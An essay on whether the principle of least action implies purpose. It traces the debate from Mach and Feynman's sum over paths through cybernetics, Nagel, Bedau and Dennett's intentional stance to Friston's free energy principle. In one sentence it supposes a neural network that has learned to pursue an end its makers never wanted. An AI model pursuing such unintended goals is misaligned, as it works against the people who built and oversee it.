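The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach attributed the economy of variational principles to human thinking. In Terekhovich's account, Mach wanted science to describe phenomena as simply and practically as possible, and held that these principles only restate Newton's laws. Max Born later agreed that such descriptions reflect our wish for economical thought, not a property of nature.

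In *Das Gesetz der Eindeutigkeit* ("The Law of Unique Determination", 1895), Joseph Petzoldt proposed replacing purpose with unique determination. He held that a stationary action is only the mathematical sign that one course of events stands out from all the others. The idea resembles Leibniz's most determined path, but without a creator who chose it. Russo Krauss (2021), in *Joseph Petzoldt and the Systematization of Ernst Mach's Philosophy*, describes Petzoldt as Mach's pupil, and Mach also relied on unique determination when he discussed least action.

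This removes the appearance of thrift but does not describe the principle very well, because the end points often don't determine a single motion. A flat throw and a high lob, for example, can start and end at the same points.

Unique determination is also too weak. The future motion of the weight on the one-sided spring is uniquely determined, although the pair of equations has no Lagrangian. Mach was right that least action adds nothing to Newton's second law once we know the forces and they come from a potential. But it does add something as a claim about which forces exist, because Newton's second law alone allows the one-sided spring. It mainly adds reciprocity between the parts of a system, which has little to do with thrift or a goal.

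Stöltzner (2002), in *The Principle of Least Action as the Logical Empiricist's Shibboleth*, finds that the logical empiricists mostly kept silent about the principle, although they wanted to rid science of metaphysics, and that its old association with teleology was not what worried them. Among them, Moritz Schlick had studied under Planck, and Hans Hahn and Philipp Frank had close ties to Göttingen, where the mathematician David Hilbert was using least action as a key concept in setting out physical theories as systems of axioms. In Stöltzner's view, the logical empiricists wrongly equated Hilbert's method with Planck's metaphysical belief in a reality behind the phenomena, and avoided both.

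Planck and Hilbert were cautious about the principle of least action. Stöltzner notes in *Can the principle of least action be considered a relativized a priori?* that both knew its mathematical pitfalls and its need for physical specification. Hilbert could use it to organise a theory without saying that nature has goals, and the logical empiricists could have accepted that use while rejecting Planck's photons.

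## The quantum explanation of stationary action and the dispute that remains, 1933–2023

The principle of least action compares a ball's real flight with alternative flights. In Newton's mechanics the alternatives are imaginary and have no effect on the ball, but in quantum theory they help determine what happens. Paul Dirac and Richard Feynman worked out how in the 1930s and 1940s, and their result explains why large bodies follow paths of stationary action. Some philosophers think it also ends the dispute over purpose.

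### From Dirac's analogy to a sum over paths

Quantum mechanics gives the probability that a particle starting in one place will later turn up in another. Physicists calculate this probability from an amplitude, which we can picture as an arrow. The probability is proportional to the square of the arrow's length. If the particle could arrive in several ways and nobody measures which one it takes, we join the arrows for all the ways tip to tail and then square the length of the resulting arrow. Arrows reinforce each other when they point the same way and cancel when they point in opposite directions.

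Physicists first wrote quantum mechanics in a form that follows a system from one instant to the next. Dirac (1933), in *The Lagrangian in Quantum Mechanics*, suspected that the Lagrangian was more fundamental, partly because the action fits easily into relativity, and looked for its place in quantum theory. He found that the amplitude for going from one position to another "corresponds to" exp(iS/ħ), where S is the action along the classical path between them.

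e^(iS/ħ)

where S is the action and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The expression represents an arrow of length 1, turned through an angle of S/ħ radians.

Dirac did not make clear what "corresponds to" meant. Feynman took up the question as a graduate student at Princeton, where he and John Wheeler had a theory in which electric charges act directly on one another after a delay. The preface to Feynman's *The Principle of Least Action in Quantum Mechanics* (2005), his 1942 doctoral thesis, explains that this theory had an action but did not fit the instant-by-instant form, so the usual methods could not turn it into a quantum theory. In his Nobel lecture, Feynman recalled that Herbert Jehle, a visiting physicist, told him about Dirac's paper and that they read it together the next day. Feynman tried treating Dirac's two quantities as equal over a very short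 time, found that he needed a constant factor, and then derived Schrödinger's equation, the standard law for how a quantum state changes.

A day or so later, Feynman thought of joining many short steps together. If we divide a flight into short intervals and choose the particle's position at each dividing moment, those positions make up a path. Each step turns the arrow by the action of that step divided by ħ, so the whole path turns it by the total action divided by ħ. Adding the arrows for every possible choice of positions therefore adds them for every path. Feynman (1948) made this the basis of the theory in *Space-Time Approach to Non-Relativistic Quantum Mechanics*. Every path contributes an arrow of the same length, and only the angle depends on the action.

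### Why most of the arrows cancel

A 1 kg ball returns to the hand after 2 seconds. A flight that goes a times as high as the true one has an action of 33.3a² − 66.7a. To make the pattern visible, suppose ħ were 1 joule-second. The table gives the direction of each flight's arrow relative to the true flight's arrow.

| Factor a | Direction (degrees) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 216 |
| 0.4 | 328 |
| 0.5 | 117 |
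| 0.6 | 306 |
| 0.7 | 172 |
| 0.8 | 76 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 76 |

The five arrows from 0.8 to 1.2 point in roughly similar directions and add up to an arrow of length 4.2. The five from 0.3 to 0.7 point in widely different directions, so their sum has a length of only 1.2. The action is stationary at the true flight, so a small change in the path hardly turns the arrow near there but turns it a lot elsewhere.

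The flight that goes half as high has about 8 joule-seconds more action than the true one, so with the real value of ħ their arrows differ by about 8 × 10³⁴ radians, or more than 10³⁴ full turns. Near that lower flight, changing the peak height by 5 × 10⁻³⁵ metres reverses the arrow, so neighbouring flights cancel almost perfectly. Near the true flight, reversing the arrow takes a much larger change of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is still only about a hundredth of the width of a proton. The flights that reinforce one another therefore lie in a band far too narrow to notice, and the ball appears to follow a single path. Dirac had already used this cancellation in 1933 to show how the classical principle emerges when ħ is very small.

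The band is wider for particles with less mass. For an electron crossing 10 centimetres of empty space at 10,000 kilometres per second, a path has to bulge sideways by about 1.2 micrometres before its arrow reverses. If a slit much narrower than that blocks most of the neighbouring paths, their arrows no longer cancel those of paths that lead off to the side, and the electron may land well away from the straight line. This is diffraction, which Newton's law cannot account for and which *A special lecture* presents as the evidence that the other paths matter.

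The sum over paths also explains why the action must be stationary but need not be least. Arrows line up around a saddle point just as they do around a minimum, and every path's arrow has the same length, whatever its action.

The quantum explanation also helps identify which quantity to use as the action. The steady motion of a free puck minimises both the sum of v² and the sum of v⁴, so we can't tell which to use by watching the puck. But the two sums would turn the arrows by different amounts, which would produce different diffraction. The ordinary Lagrangian, with half the mass times v², leads to Schrödinger's equation, which agrees with experiment. The action is still not unique, since the ball's action can be rewritten so that height does not appear in it. This turns all the arrows by the same angle and leaves every probability unchanged.

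### The case against foresight

Ben-Menahem (2018), in *Causation in Science*, argues that this explanation "completely defeats the teleological interpretation" of least action, which no earlier explanation had done. Michael Stöltzner had similarly written in 1994 that the idea of a particle behaving as if it acted intentionally breaks down once we look at the sum over paths.

"For the first time" is questionable. Huygens's wave theory had already explained the paths of light without attributing foresight to it, and *Going to Where the Action Is* (2022) holds that mathematical challenges to least action had ended teleology in physics. But those challenges mainly counted against the idea that nature is thrifty. They did not explain why the action of a thrown ball should be stationary, which the sum over paths does.

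The sum also removes the main reason for suspecting foresight, which was that the end of the flight appears among the inputs. We can calculate an arrow for every possible end point without knowing where the ball will be caught, and the ball is likely to turn up where the arrows reinforce one another. Feynman showed that we can cut the sum at any moment and collect everything from earlier times into the wave function, which does not depend on what happens to the particle afterwards. He compared the spread of the wave function to Huygens's construction, with action in place of time.

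Feynman still told students in *A special lecture* that a particle "smells all the paths in the neighborhood" and chooses the one with the least action. This description of his own theory is misleading, because the sum includes every path with equal weight and no part of it ranks the paths or selects one. So even in quantum theory, the ball is not an optimizer by mechanism.

Gondran and Gondran (2012), in *The Principle of Least Action as interpreted by Nature*, try to remove the apparent foresight from least action without leaving classical mechanics. They trace Poincaré's complaint about the molecule that seems to know its destination to a confusion between two kinds of action. They call one the Euler–Lagrange action. An observer who sees a thrown ball return to the hand after T seconds can minimise this action between the throw and the catch and work out that the ball left at 5T metres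 per second. The launch seems to depend on the catch because the observer is reasoning backwards from the catch.

The Hamilton–Jacobi action, as Gondran and Gondran call it, starts instead from a launch velocity for every height, and a local equation carries it forward in time without using the catch. The ball's velocity is the slope of this action with respect to height, divided by the ball's mass. If the launch velocity is 10 metres per second at every height, the slope for a 1 kg ball after t seconds is 10 − 10t, which matches Newton's law. They conclude that this action "seems to be the action used by Nature".

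They are right that we can use an action without fixing the end point, but it does not follow that nature uses one. Their method requires a velocity at every height, including heights where there is no ball, whereas Newton's law needs only the ball's velocity. Their method also fails where possible paths cross. If the weight on the spring has a period of 2 seconds and we release it from rest, it reaches the centre after half a second from any distance, but its speed there depends on the distance. No single slope at the centre can give all these speeds, though Newton's law still predicts the motion.

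### Glick's reply to Ben-Menahem

Glick agrees that balls do not look ahead but doubts that quantum theory settles the matter. He takes Ben-Menahem's argument to be roughly that least action involves no purpose because it is a limiting case of the sum over paths, which involves no purpose.

One of Glick's objections is that the derivation gives exactly the classical principle only in the limit where ħ is zero, and ħ is small but not zero. Strictly speaking, least action is false, so a derivation from true premises could hardly establish it. For the ball this matters very little, since the flights that contribute significantly lie within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres of the classical one. It seems enough to explain why the principle is so nearly true.

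Glick also doubts that the agreement shows which theory explains the other. Any quantum theory that disagreed with least action about large bodies would have failed already, so Feynman's agreement is unsurprising. But the two theories are not equivalent in the way that Newton's law and stationary action are, because only the sum over paths predicts diffraction. Glick accepts that the sum over paths is more general in this respect, but replies that least action is more general in another, since it applies to any possible law of motion, whereas the sum over paths belongs to a particular quantum dynamics. This reply is not very convincing, because Feynman's rule also leaves the Lagrangian open, and his derivation covers a wide range of Lagrangians.

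Glick's argument that the sum doesn't describe a causal mechanism is stronger. When ripples on a pond interfere, water moves up and down at a definite place. The paths of a single ball run through ordinary space, but for two balls each path is a joint history of both, and we need six numbers to specify each point on it. Glick says that unless this six-dimensional space is physically real, interference between the paths is only a metaphor. Feynman also found that the important paths are so jagged that the speed between successive positions grows without limit as the time between them shrinks.

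Terekhovich reports that physicists generally regard the paths as tools for calculation, though he proposes that a system really moves along all of them in a separate realm of possibility. If the paths are only tools, Feynman's theory does not supply a causal process to replace a purposive one. This is a good objection to the view that quantum theory has uncovered the mechanism behind least action. It weakens the case against foresight less, because the calculation needs no advance knowledge of the catch, whatever the arrows represent.

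Finally, Glick points out that a derived principle may still reveal something real. As with the chess program and its circuits, even a perfect derivation of least action would leave open whether the principle is teleological.

### Constraint or coincidence

Glick thinks the principle of stationary action is not teleological in the usual sense. The end point is one of the premises, so the principle explains the ball's route to the hand but not why it arrives there. If the ball had a goal, the goal would have to be stationary action, which is a feature of the whole flight rather than a state the ball reaches. There is also no reason to call a stationary path the best one. Glick considers Fermat's principle different because the quickest path is optimal in a clear sense. This concedes too much, since light in a round mirror also takes a route slower than neighbouring ones.

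Glick instead treats least action as a constraint on whole histories, using an idea from the philosopher Marc Lange. Suppose someone releases a marble from rest inside a bowl. We can explain why it never climbs above its starting height by following the forces on it from moment to moment, or by citing the conservation of energy, which rules out a higher climb whatever the shape of the bowl. Lange asks whether conservation of energy is a coincidence, meaning that gravity, electricity and the other forces each happen to conserve it, or a constraint that any force would have had to obey. A principle is a constraint, in his sense, if it would still hold under different laws of motion.

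Glick argues that least action does well on this test. When relativity replaced Newton's second law, the principle survived with a new Lagrangian, which is why Planck ranked it so highly. Its survival would be puzzling if it were a coincidence. Lange himself observed that people have more often interpreted least action as a coincidence, and Glick leaves the question to physics.

The test is hard to apply, as Glick partly admits. The one-sided spring has no Lagrangian unless we add imaginary variables, so least action would not survive every change in the laws. If we consider only laws that have a Lagrangian, least action survives automatically. Quantum theory may also explain the coincidence that puzzles Glick. Whatever Lagrangian we put into Feynman's sum, the arrows line up where the action is stationary, so large bodies would obey a least-action principle under many different forces. Least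 action would then be as resilient as Glick says, but its resilience would follow from quantum theory, and that favours Ben-Menahem.

Ben-Menahem also classes least action as a constraint, but she calls it causal because she counts any constraint on change as causal. Lange calls such constraints non-causal. Farr (2021), in *Review of Causation in Science*, notes that Ben-Menahem regards this difference as partly a matter of terminology, and finds her criterion hard to apply. For example, if time travel were possible, the requirement that history be consistent would prevent travellers from killing their younger selves. This requirement restricts what can change, yet philosophers often cite it as a non-causal explanation.

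People in this debate still disagree about whether stationary action helps explain how a ball or a ray of light moves, or is only a consequence of the laws that do. More observations will not settle this, because both sides predict the same paths. Hardly anyone in the debate now believes that the ball or the light foresees where it is going.

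## Separating goal-directed systems from falling stones, 1943–1987

While philosophers argued over whether a ball's path shows purpose, engineers were building machines that steered themselves towards targets. These machines obeyed ordinary physical laws, but it was natural to describe them by their goals. From the 1940s on, philosophers spent less time on whether nature has purposes and more on which physical systems are goal-directed and what distinguishes them from a falling stone.

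Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, pointed out in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that before Newton people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He left open whether the modern distinction between goal-directed systems and other systems has an objective basis. Suppes (2012) quotes the passage in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*.

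### Steering by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it had to forecast from tracking data where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. This work led to a short essay, written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

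In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an outside observer can see. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from an external source, as with a thrown ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this test. A clock fails because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any final position, and a gun fails because someone can fire it at random.

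The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning that it uses its error, the gap between its present state and the goal, to reduce that error. Suppose a torpedo points 20 degrees to the right of a ship's noise, and once a second it turns back by k times the error. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − k. The table gives the error in degrees, with a minus sign for headings to the left of the noise.

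| k | Start | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 20 | −10 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 2.5 | 20 | −30 | 45 | −67.5 |

In the last row, every correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to cerebellar disease, in which a patient's hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Gradient descent on the flight of the thrown ball follows the same rule, where k is 2/3 and the error is the distance of the factor a from 1.

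"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This definition answers the old complaint that teleology makes a later event cause an earlier one, because a torpedo that steers by sound turns only after the sound reaches it. It also separates a thrown ball from the torpedo, which follows a moving target as a heat-seeking missile does.

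A marble in a bowl is harder to exclude. When it is off-centre, a force that grows with distance pushes it back towards the bottom, so its error does control its motion. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble as passive, because the energy for its return came from whoever pushed it up the side. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a vulture soaring towards a carcass on rising air surely has a goal, so the source of the energy seems to be the wrong test.

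### Taylor's reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay in 1950, objecting to its definition of behaviour, its use of the word "correlation" and the idea of a system reaching a final condition. Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their essay. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the dispute to the charge that talk of purpose is superfluous because efficient causes explain everything such a machine does.

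Efficient causes do explain it, and the essay never denied this, but that explanation doesn't rule out a goal, just as it doesn't for a chess program.

Taylor's better argument was that we cannot identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with a bang, a hole in a hull, a destroyed torpedo and a sunken ship, and we choose the ship as the target because we know what navies want. The feedback definition partly answers this. The error that steers the torpedo is its angle to a noise, so it will follow a decoy that makes the right noise and pass by a silent ship. By this definition, its goal is the source of the noise. An observer could discover this by experimenting with decoys, but not by watching successful attacks, however many there were.

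The feedback definition has more trouble with goals that do not exist. A cat may wait for an hour at a mousehole with no mouse behind it, as the philosopher Israel Scheffler later pointed out, and no signal can come from a mouse that isn't there. In a second paper, Taylor based his own account on desires and beliefs, including beliefs that the agent has never thought about. This account covers the cat, which can believe that a mouse is there, but it excludes the torpedo unless we are willing to say that torpedoes have beliefs.

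### Many routes to one end

Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher at Cambridge, proposed a test in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) that requires neither feedback nor beliefs. A system's behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same end by different routes when conditions differ. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* repeats an example from the British theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. If a rat has learned to run through a maze to a food box and an experimenter then floods the maze, the rat will swim to the box. Swimming takes quite different muscle movements from running, so a list of the movements the rat had learned would not have predicted this.

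Braithwaite thought explanation by goals was most useful when we have learned from experience, rather than deduced from causal laws, the range of conditions under which a system reaches its goal. Someone who has watched rats can predict that a rat will get to the food even if they don't know how its muscles work.

Sommerhoff had given a more exact definition, directive correlation, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). A response is directively correlated with its circumstances if some earlier condition affects both, and if changing that condition would have changed both so that the response still achieved the goal. For an anti-aircraft gun, the earlier condition is the aircraft's speed while the crew tracks it. If a shell takes 5 seconds to arrive, the gun must aim 500 metres ahead of an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, and 600 metres ahead of one flying at 120. A gun with its lead stuck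 at 500 metres will also hit the slower aircraft, so a single success is not enough to show a goal. That gun's aim is not directively correlated with the aircraft's path, because it would have missed the faster one.

The marble passes Braithwaite's test. It reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, by many routes. It still gets there if someone flicks it on the way, which philosophers call persistence. A pendulum hanging in air also returns to rest after a gust of wind. Unless we also require that the restoring force could have failed to match the displacement, both arguably satisfy Sommerhoff's definition too, with the push as the earlier condition, the displacement as the circumstance and the force as the response. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because marbles and pendulums pass the tests though hardly anyone thinks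 they have goals. Alex Flint's definition of optimization, written for AI safety in 2020, has the same problem with the marble.

Bedau also counts the endless swinging of a frictionless pendulum as a state that the pendulum maintains. This seems wrong, since a push would permanently change its swing. Marbles and pendulums settle only because of friction, which the usual principle of least action does not cover. The principle does cover a thrown ball, but the ball fails the test of persistence because it does not return to its path after a gust of wind. The equilibrium problem therefore does not revive the old case for purpose in least action, since it arises for a different set of systems.

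### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel tried to solve the problem in 1961 and returned to it in his Dewey Lectures of 1977. He held that in a goal-directed system, a change in one variable would carry the system away from its goal if changes in others did not compensate. He also required the variables to be independent: within certain limits, the laws of nature must allow any value of one to occur at the same moment as any value of the others.

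A heated house shows the difference. Suppose the house loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. If the heater always gives 2,000 watts and the outside air is at 0°C, the house settles at 20°C. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the house cools and then returns to 20°C, much as the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl. The table shows what happens when the weather changes for longer, with and without a thermostat set to 20°C.

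| Outside (°C) | House with constant heater (°C) | House with thermostat (°C) | Average heating with thermostat (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 1,500 |

In the house with the constant heater, only the heat loss through the walls compensates, and the indoor and outdoor temperatures determine that loss by physical law. In the house with the thermostat, the heater's output compensates, and no law of nature connects that output to the temperature of the living room. If we cut the wire between the thermostat and the heater, the heater can be on or off at any room temperature. Nagel's condition therefore holds for the house with the thermostat.

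The pendulum does not meet the requirement that a disturbance and the response to it be independent. If a gust pushes a 1 kg bob on a 1-metre string 10 centimetres to one side, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of about 1 newton. With that bob and string, no other force is possible at that position.

Nagel's example in 1977 was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. When the governor is not connected to the engine, any speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Nagel added that if a law of nature linked speed and spread, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed. Whether a system counts as goal-directed therefore depends on which laws we recognise. Suppes reports that Nagel accepted this dependence, and treats it as an honest admission about the state of science.

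Nagel also discussed least action in answering biologists who claimed that explanation by goals belongs to biology alone. One of his replies, according to Suppes, was that we can correctly use extremal principles (laws that pick out a minimum or maximum) to state classical mechanics in teleological language. If mechanics allows this wording, the wording cannot show that living things need a special kind of explanation. It also cannot show that a ball has goals, because Nagel's test concerns how the parts of a system compensate for one another, and nothing in the ball's flight compensates for a gust.

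### Rubber bands, magnets and broken bowls

The main objection to Nagel's condition is that it is unclear which variables must be independent. Even a simple pendulum satisfies a literal reading of the condition, since its bob can pass through a given position at any speed. Bedau works through several more careful versions and finds a problem with each.

| Requirement | Bedau's problem case |
|---|---|
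| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length varies with the temperature |
| There are two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| The two restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water fail |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they keep these forces in balance |
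| The forces are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | A marble in a bowl passes |

Nagel adopted the last version after criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. The thermostat and the governor satisfy it, because the balance disappears when we take them apart. Bedau replies that the bowl satisfies it too, because nothing returns the marble to the centre if we smash the bowl.

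Bedau seems to be right that independence does not solve the problem. A defender of Nagel could say that disconnecting a governor removes only the link between the engine and the spinning arms, whereas smashing the bowl destroys the source of the restoring force. But we can also bend the bowl, which changes the force on the marble at any given distance from the centre. The independence condition does point towards a real difference, though. A thermostat and a governor each contain a part that measures one quantity and uses the result to control another, and the bowl does not. Having such a part is not enough to make a system an optimizer by mechanism, since a thermostat compares two temperatures but never two courses of action.

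More complicated causes do not make a system goal-directed either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. He concludes that the missing element is value, because the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would help the animal and be part of a goal-directed system, even though the mechanics were unchanged.

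Bedau's account revives Aristotle's requirement that an end be something good. It handles the marble well, but it makes having a goal depend on facts outside the system. A torpedo that turns back and homes in on the submarine that fired it benefits nobody on board, yet its steering is still goal-directed. Bedau could answer that torpedoes usually benefit the people who fire them, but that would not cover a neural network that has learned to pursue an end its makers never wanted. Such an end might benefit no one, and people would still have good reason to call it a goal.

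### Firms and gases

Paul Samuelson compared deliberate and physical maximising in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970). Economists assume that a firm chooses how much labour to hire so as to make the most profit. Let R(v) be what the firm earns, before wages, with v units of labour. It chooses v when the wage is p, and v′ when the wage is p′. Each choice is at least as profitable as the other would have been at the same wage:

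R(v) − pv ≥ R(v′) − pv′

R(v′) − p′v′ ≥ R(v) − p′v

Adding the two lines and cancelling R(v) and R(v′) gives

(p′ − p)(v′ − v) ≤ 0

A higher wage therefore never leads the firm to hire more labour, whatever the details of its business.

A gas in a cylinder at a fixed temperature obeys the same inequality. It settles at the volume that minimises its free energy plus the product of the outside pressure and the volume. If p is the pressure and v the volume, the same steps show that a higher pressure never makes the gas expand. Samuelson pointed out that pressure and volume are related in the same way as the wage and the amount of labour.

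The firm's managers may compare several plans before they decide, while nothing in the gas compares alternatives. Since both obey the inequality, we cannot use it to tell whether a system compared alternatives. The inequality would also hold for a firm that found the most profitable plan by chance and kept to it out of habit, provided that it found the new best plan by chance whenever wages changed.

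Samuelson had no patience with people who force analogies between physics and economics, and he noted that maximum principles do not cover all of economics either. He could not usefully relate his own early model of business cycles, in which investment depends on changes in spending, to any maximum problem. Like the spring whose stiffness depends on a body it does not affect, the model has definite laws of motion but no obvious quantity that they optimise.

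### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do in essays from 1971 onwards, several of which he collected in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of its construction. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, we are right to attribute a goal to a thing when doing so gives us predictive power we would otherwise lack.

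A chess computer is the clearest case of a goal-directed system. Nobody could predict its next move by following the currents in its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by asking which move would best help it to win. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses this example and two others of Dennett's, a thermostat and a stone. The thermostat is a borderline case because "switch on the heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions and predict nearly the same behaviour.

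If we assume that the stone wants to reach the ground, we can predict where it will end up, but not explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's law does both. If we instead assume that the stone wants to make its action stationary, and we know where and when its flight ends, we can also predict the parabola exactly. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to justify attributing a goal.

Dennett's lectern example shows that attributing a goal to something must also help us predict what we couldn't predict before. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will stay there, but we knew that already. Attributing a goal to the stone is similar, since the force law is as short as the Lagrangian and gives the same path. We also don't need beliefs to explain the stone's behaviour. A chess computer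 given the wrong position will play a move that is good for that position but perhaps terrible on the real board. Nothing in a stone's flight corresponds to such a mistake.

This seems to make goals depend on our ignorance, because a being that could calculate everything from physics would not need the intentional stance. Dennett replied with a story about Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders some shares. He argued that the Martians have missed a real pattern if they do not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. This pattern is an example of Braithwaite's plasticity, and it gives the intentional stance an objective basis. The line between goal-directed systems and other systems is still not sharp, because the stance's usefulness is a matter of degree. AI researchers have since tried to measure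 that degree with formulas.

For Dennett, a system that we can predict richly and reliably in this way has the goals we attribute to it, whatever its internal workings. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game go. AlphaGo normally searches ahead through possible moves, but its policy network, the part that proposes moves, plays at a high level even without the search. The shortest useful description of that network is that it wants to win, although it simply turns a position into a move. The intentional stance can thus tell us when a network can usefully be described as an optimizer, but we would have to examine its internal workings to find out whether it works by optimizing.

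## The free energy principle and the return of least action as an account of agency, 2006–2026

Dennett attributed goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to derive a similar way of describing systems from physics. In 2006 Friston and two colleagues proposed that the brain works by keeping a quantity called free energy small. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), he extended the idea to every "thing" that stays separate from its surroundings. The resulting free energy principle is a variational law, and its supporters present it as a form of least action. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues write that the theory "can be read as a physics of sentience".

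### Free energy and surprise

This free energy comes from statistics and is not the energy of a gas in a cylinder. It depends on an observation b and a guess about the hidden causes of b:

F = −ln p(b) + D

The first term, the surprise of the observation, is large when b is improbable. D measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities given b. D is zero for a perfect guess and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than the surprise.

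Suppose a lizard spends 80 per cent of its time in the sun. Its skin is warm 90 per cent of the time in the sun and 20 per cent of the time in the shade. So its skin is cold 24 per cent of the time, and cold skin has a surprise of 1.43. A lizard with cold skin is in the shade two times out of three. The table shows the free energy of several guesses when the skin is cold.

| Guessed probability of shade | D | Free energy |
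|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.49 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.58 |

The lizard can lower its free energy by improving the guess, which corresponds to perception. It can also move into the sun, where its skin will probably warm up, and warm skin has a surprise of only 0.27. Friston calls this combination of perception and action "active inference".

The free energy principle uses the state a system is usually in as its substitute for a goal. Warm skin has low surprise because this lizard's skin is usually warm, not because the formula makes warmth good for the lizard. A lizard that spent most of its life cold would lower its surprise by staying cold.

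### What the mathematics establishes

The principle applies to systems with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the inside gives us no more information about the outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* gives a cell membrane as an example.

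*On Bayesian mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) defines the action of a path as minus the logarithm of its probability, given where the system starts. This is a different quantity from Hamilton's action. If a system could take three paths, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their actions would be 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. The path of least action is therefore the most likely path by definition.

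To calculate Hamilton's action, we need only the energies, so we can use it to find an unknown motion. To calculate this one, we must already know how the system moves. Take a linear system whose state x changes at the rate f(x), plus random disturbances of constant strength Γ. Apart from a constant, the action of a path is

∫ (x′ − f(x))² / 4Γ dt

where x′ is the actual rate of change. The integral is zero when the system follows its own rule exactly. We can write down such an integral for any rule at all, so, as with Bateman's mirror, its existence tells us nothing about the system.

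The step from likely paths to inference uses the blanket. Each state of the blanket has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If these match one to one, an observer can infer the likely external state from the internal one. The house with the constant heater settles at 15°C when the air outside is at −5°C, and at 20°C when it is at 0°C. We could therefore label an indoor temperature of 15°C with the belief that it is −5°C outside. The labels would change with the weather, so the house would appear to track it.

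In the theory, each label is a probability distribution over external states. Ramstead and colleagues set this distribution equal to the correct one given the system's own states. D is then zero and free energy equals surprise, so the most likely path also has the least free energy.

Under these assumptions, Friston and colleagues derive a correspondence between internal states and probabilities of external states. They interpret these probabilities as the system's beliefs, changes in them as inference, and the system's usual states as what it expects or prefers. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) extends the result to behaviour. If random disturbances inside the organism are negligible, its most likely course of action minimises expected free energy, the corresponding quantity for a whole trajectory.

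Engineers also build programs that calculate expected free energy for several plans and carry out the best one. Such a program is an optimizer by mechanism. The theorem doesn't show that an organism performs this calculation, just as the ball doesn't perform the gradient descent that finds its path.

### Wording the "as if"

Friston and colleagues have usually been careful about the step from correspondence to belief. In 2019 Friston wrote that the mathematics "allows one to interpret" internal states as making inferences. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) states that a thing "can be construed as" performing elementary inference, and it stipulates that a thing is something with a Markov blanket. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* (2021) says that internal states "appear to infer" external ones. Ramstead and colleagues describe systems that "look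 as if" they estimate probabilities. They use "belief" only for a probability distribution, and call the principle "not a metaphysical statement about what things 'really are'".

The same paper also contains stronger claims, including that anything that persists with a given structure must encode a model of its environment. On the paper's own definitions, this means only that we can match the thing's internal states to probabilities of external ones. Readers who understand "model" in its ordinary sense will think it means much more.

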